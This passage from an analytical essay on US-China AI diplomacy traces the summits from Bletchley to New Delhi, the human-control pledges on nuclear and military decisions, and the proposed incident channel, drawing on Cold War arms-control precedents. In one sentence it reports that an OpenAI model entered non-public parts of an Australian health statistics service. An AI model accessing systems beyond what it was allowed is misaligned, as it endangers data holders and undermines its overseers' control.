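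The most relevant warning is that states may reject an agreement they consider unfair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and others concluded in a 2025 study, summarised by Hatz, that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and each gained from restraint. Boudreaux expects a broad AI agreement to remain unlikely until the major powers similarly agree on what stability would mean.

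The choice of measure could favour one side. A limit on perplexity would stop the leading companies first and give their rivals time to catch up, while controls on chip supplies would hold back countries that cannot make their own. The United States and China might therefore prefer different measures for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The Reagan administration had such reasons when it favoured a method of measuring nuclear yields that could not have supported a complete test ban.

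## What have states agreed on AI so far, and did science bring it about?

Governments have made several agreements about the dangers of advanced AI since 2023, but none limits how capable a model may be. Those that include both the United States and China are political statements with no legal force. In the clearest of them, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Scientists' warnings helped bring about the first international declaration, but there is little sign that a scientific assessment shaped what the two countries later agreed.

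### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At a summit on 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They also promised to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks, and Yoshua Bengio's international report grew out of the summit. The governments therefore agreed that AI could cause serious harm before they had a joint scientific assessment of the risks.

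Scientists had still helped bring about the summit. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the British government announced its summit the following month. The statement expressed expert opinion rather than a shared scientific model. The declaration required almost nothing of the countries that joined it, so they had little reason to test that opinion first.

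Three more summits followed.

| Summit | Who agreed | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union, but not China | Work out the level at which a model's risks become severe |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Make AI open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Cooperate voluntarily on access, security and economic benefits |

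The ministers in Seoul came closest to asking for a common measure. They wanted to identify capability thresholds beyond which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards, and sixteen companies promised to set their own. But governments did not agree on a shared threshold at the Paris summit. The New Delhi declaration attracted both superpowers partly because, like the Paris Agreement on climate, it required so little of them.

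The United Nations has a separate process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is an annual meeting open to every member state. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with its scientific panel, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's reports give delegates a common starting point, but the two chairs only summarise the discussion, and states don't have to negotiate limits on AI. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military uses of AI.

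The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it. But the treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, it lets governments exempt national security, and China has not signed it.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The Chinese government published the same commitment, so neither side could easily deny it later. But the leaders signed no treaty and arranged no inspections.

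The statement was not based on a scientific model, and the United States had already adopted the policy. In its 2022 nuclear review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop", and Britain and France made similar promises that year. The reasons for the policy were also known before modern AI. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false, and a machine programmed to trust the satellite would have reported an attack. The policy also requires presidents to give up very little, because they want to make this decision themselves.

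### A dialogue and a hotline

The Biden administration held one round of talks on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Under Donald Trump, news of a planned dialogue emerged on 21 July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). On 20 September, US and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI in New York, where the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, pressed for a way for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

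Trump and Xi met in Washington from 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes the meeting as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Xi said people could and should keep AI under human control. Trump had written that morning that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which suggested he still opposed new restrictions.

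The governments announced the results separately, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text is almost identical but uses "AI" throughout, although the White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence", a term Trump dislikes, with "super intelligence".

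Some people compared the U.S.-China incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but neither government specified what would count as an incident (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries' armed forces also planned a memorandum on crisis communications, according to *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (Associated Press, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, soon wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

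Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or how the other side should respond. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that China's summary of the September agreement did not mention Bessent's plans for testing.

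### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Accounts of what they agreed on AI differ considerably.

| Statement | Who made it | In Xinhua's account of the meeting? |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control | Xi, at the meeting | Yes, as Xi's view rather than a joint commitment |
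| "Minimum guardrails" for AI would be good | Trump, in a television interview that day | No |
| Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, in a television interview the next day | No |

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for stable relations. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry also reported that Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it described no agreed safety mechanism.

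Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought there should be at least minimum guardrails for AI. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. The two positions are compatible if he meant a bilateral understanding with China, but he did not explain.

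Bessent's account is more specific, though it contains two different promises. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first promise would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. If Xi accepted either one, it would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. Xinhua's report mentions no such promise. That does not prove Xi refused, since such reports are selective, but in 2024 both governments published the nuclear commitment.

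Neither Xinhua nor Bessent reported any result from the November round of the AI dialogue, and it isn't clear from their accounts whether officials held a separate session. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What moved the two governments?

The first question in the test applied to the ozone treaty is whether the science came before the change of position. Both international assessments of AI had published reports by September 2026, so the order fits. But the first plans for a dialogue became public in July, when the UN panel had just reported and the breach of Hugging Face was just coming to light. Officials had probably begun planning before either event.

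There is little evidence that decision-makers used the assessments. In November, Bessent explained the dialogue in strategic terms, citing shared risks and the need to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The American government had also voted against the UN panel. Xi's language about human control resembles the scientists' warnings, but he cites no finding to support it in the public accounts of either meeting.

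An incident is a more plausible influence, at least on the alert channel. On 18 September CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an intelligence report prepared with AI's help had wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components. Negotiators met two days after CNN's report, and the governments announced the channel six days after that. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, stresses this sequence but acknowledges that neither government had linked the two events. American officials could have known about the mistake for months, so it may have influenced them before the public heard of it. It may also have had no influence.

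The wording of the September texts shows no sign of scientific influence either. The texts contain no threshold, list of dangerous abilities or standard test. The promise of human involvement does not depend on any estimate of how fast AI is improving or how likely it is to escape control.

Strategic interest could have produced the same result without the assessments. Neither country wants to fight a war over a software error, and a communication channel takes little effort to set up. Domestic politics may also have contributed, since prominent figures in technology and politics had been calling for stricter rules for weeks. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times said the United States wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. The public record is too thin to show how much any of these motives mattered. Scientists helped make the danger of AI a normal subject for heads of government,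 which may be why it was on the agenda, but they do not seem to have supplied the terms.

### Is a simple promise enough?

These agreements suggest that leaders can accept a simple rule without a shared model. The Cold War offers good precedents. For example, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to install a direct link between their capitals without first having to calculate the probability of an accidental war. As with mirror bacteria, the precaution was worth taking anyway because it imposed only a small burden.

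The opposite view is that such promises are empty until somebody defines them and checks compliance. The ship incident supports this view. An analyst wrote the faulty report, commanders prepared the operation, and by Huxiu's account a senior analyst stopped it at the last moment. If the senior analyst had missed the mistake, Americans would have boarded the ship with humans involved at every stage. That would not have broken the rule Bessent described, and boarding one cargo ship might not have counted as a "major" operation anyway.

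The value of human review depends on how well people check the machine's work. Suppose AI-assisted reports wrongly recommend military action 20 times a year. A reviewer with enough time and independent information might catch 90 per cent of the mistakes, leaving two. A hurried reviewer who usually trusts the software might catch half, leaving ten. Both reviewers satisfy a rule that a human must be involved. A useful rule would have to specify what the reviewer must know and how long they have to decide, and outsiders couldn't easily confirm that an army followed it.

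The incident channel has a similar problem. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Under the American proposal, each side would report incidents that threatened national security, but according to Huxiu, it is not settled who would decide which incidents qualify. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, though the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The American government might reasonably regard that as a company's mistake, while a Chinese official who found the same model in a Chinese ministry's computers might not.

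Governments can settle such definitions without a model of the overall danger. The 1963 hotline agreement specified the equipment and the cable's route. In 1971 the superpowers promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. AI negotiators could likewise list events that require a warning, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign military network. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. This would need some shared science, but much less than forecasting a catastrophe would.

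Checking that governments keep a promise matters most when the promise stops them from doing something they want to do, as the secret Soviet biological weapons programme showed. The promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is less likely to be broken, because leaders already want to decide for themselves whether to use them. A similar promise for ordinary military operations would be harder to keep, since an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

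On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department unilaterally tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He insisted that this competition did not affect the promise on military AI, and Huxiu reports that American negotiators had kept chip controls out of the September talks. Separating the two subjects probably made it easier to agree on a dialogue. But China has reason to suspect that a treaty enforced by counting chips would serve the same purpose as the export controls.
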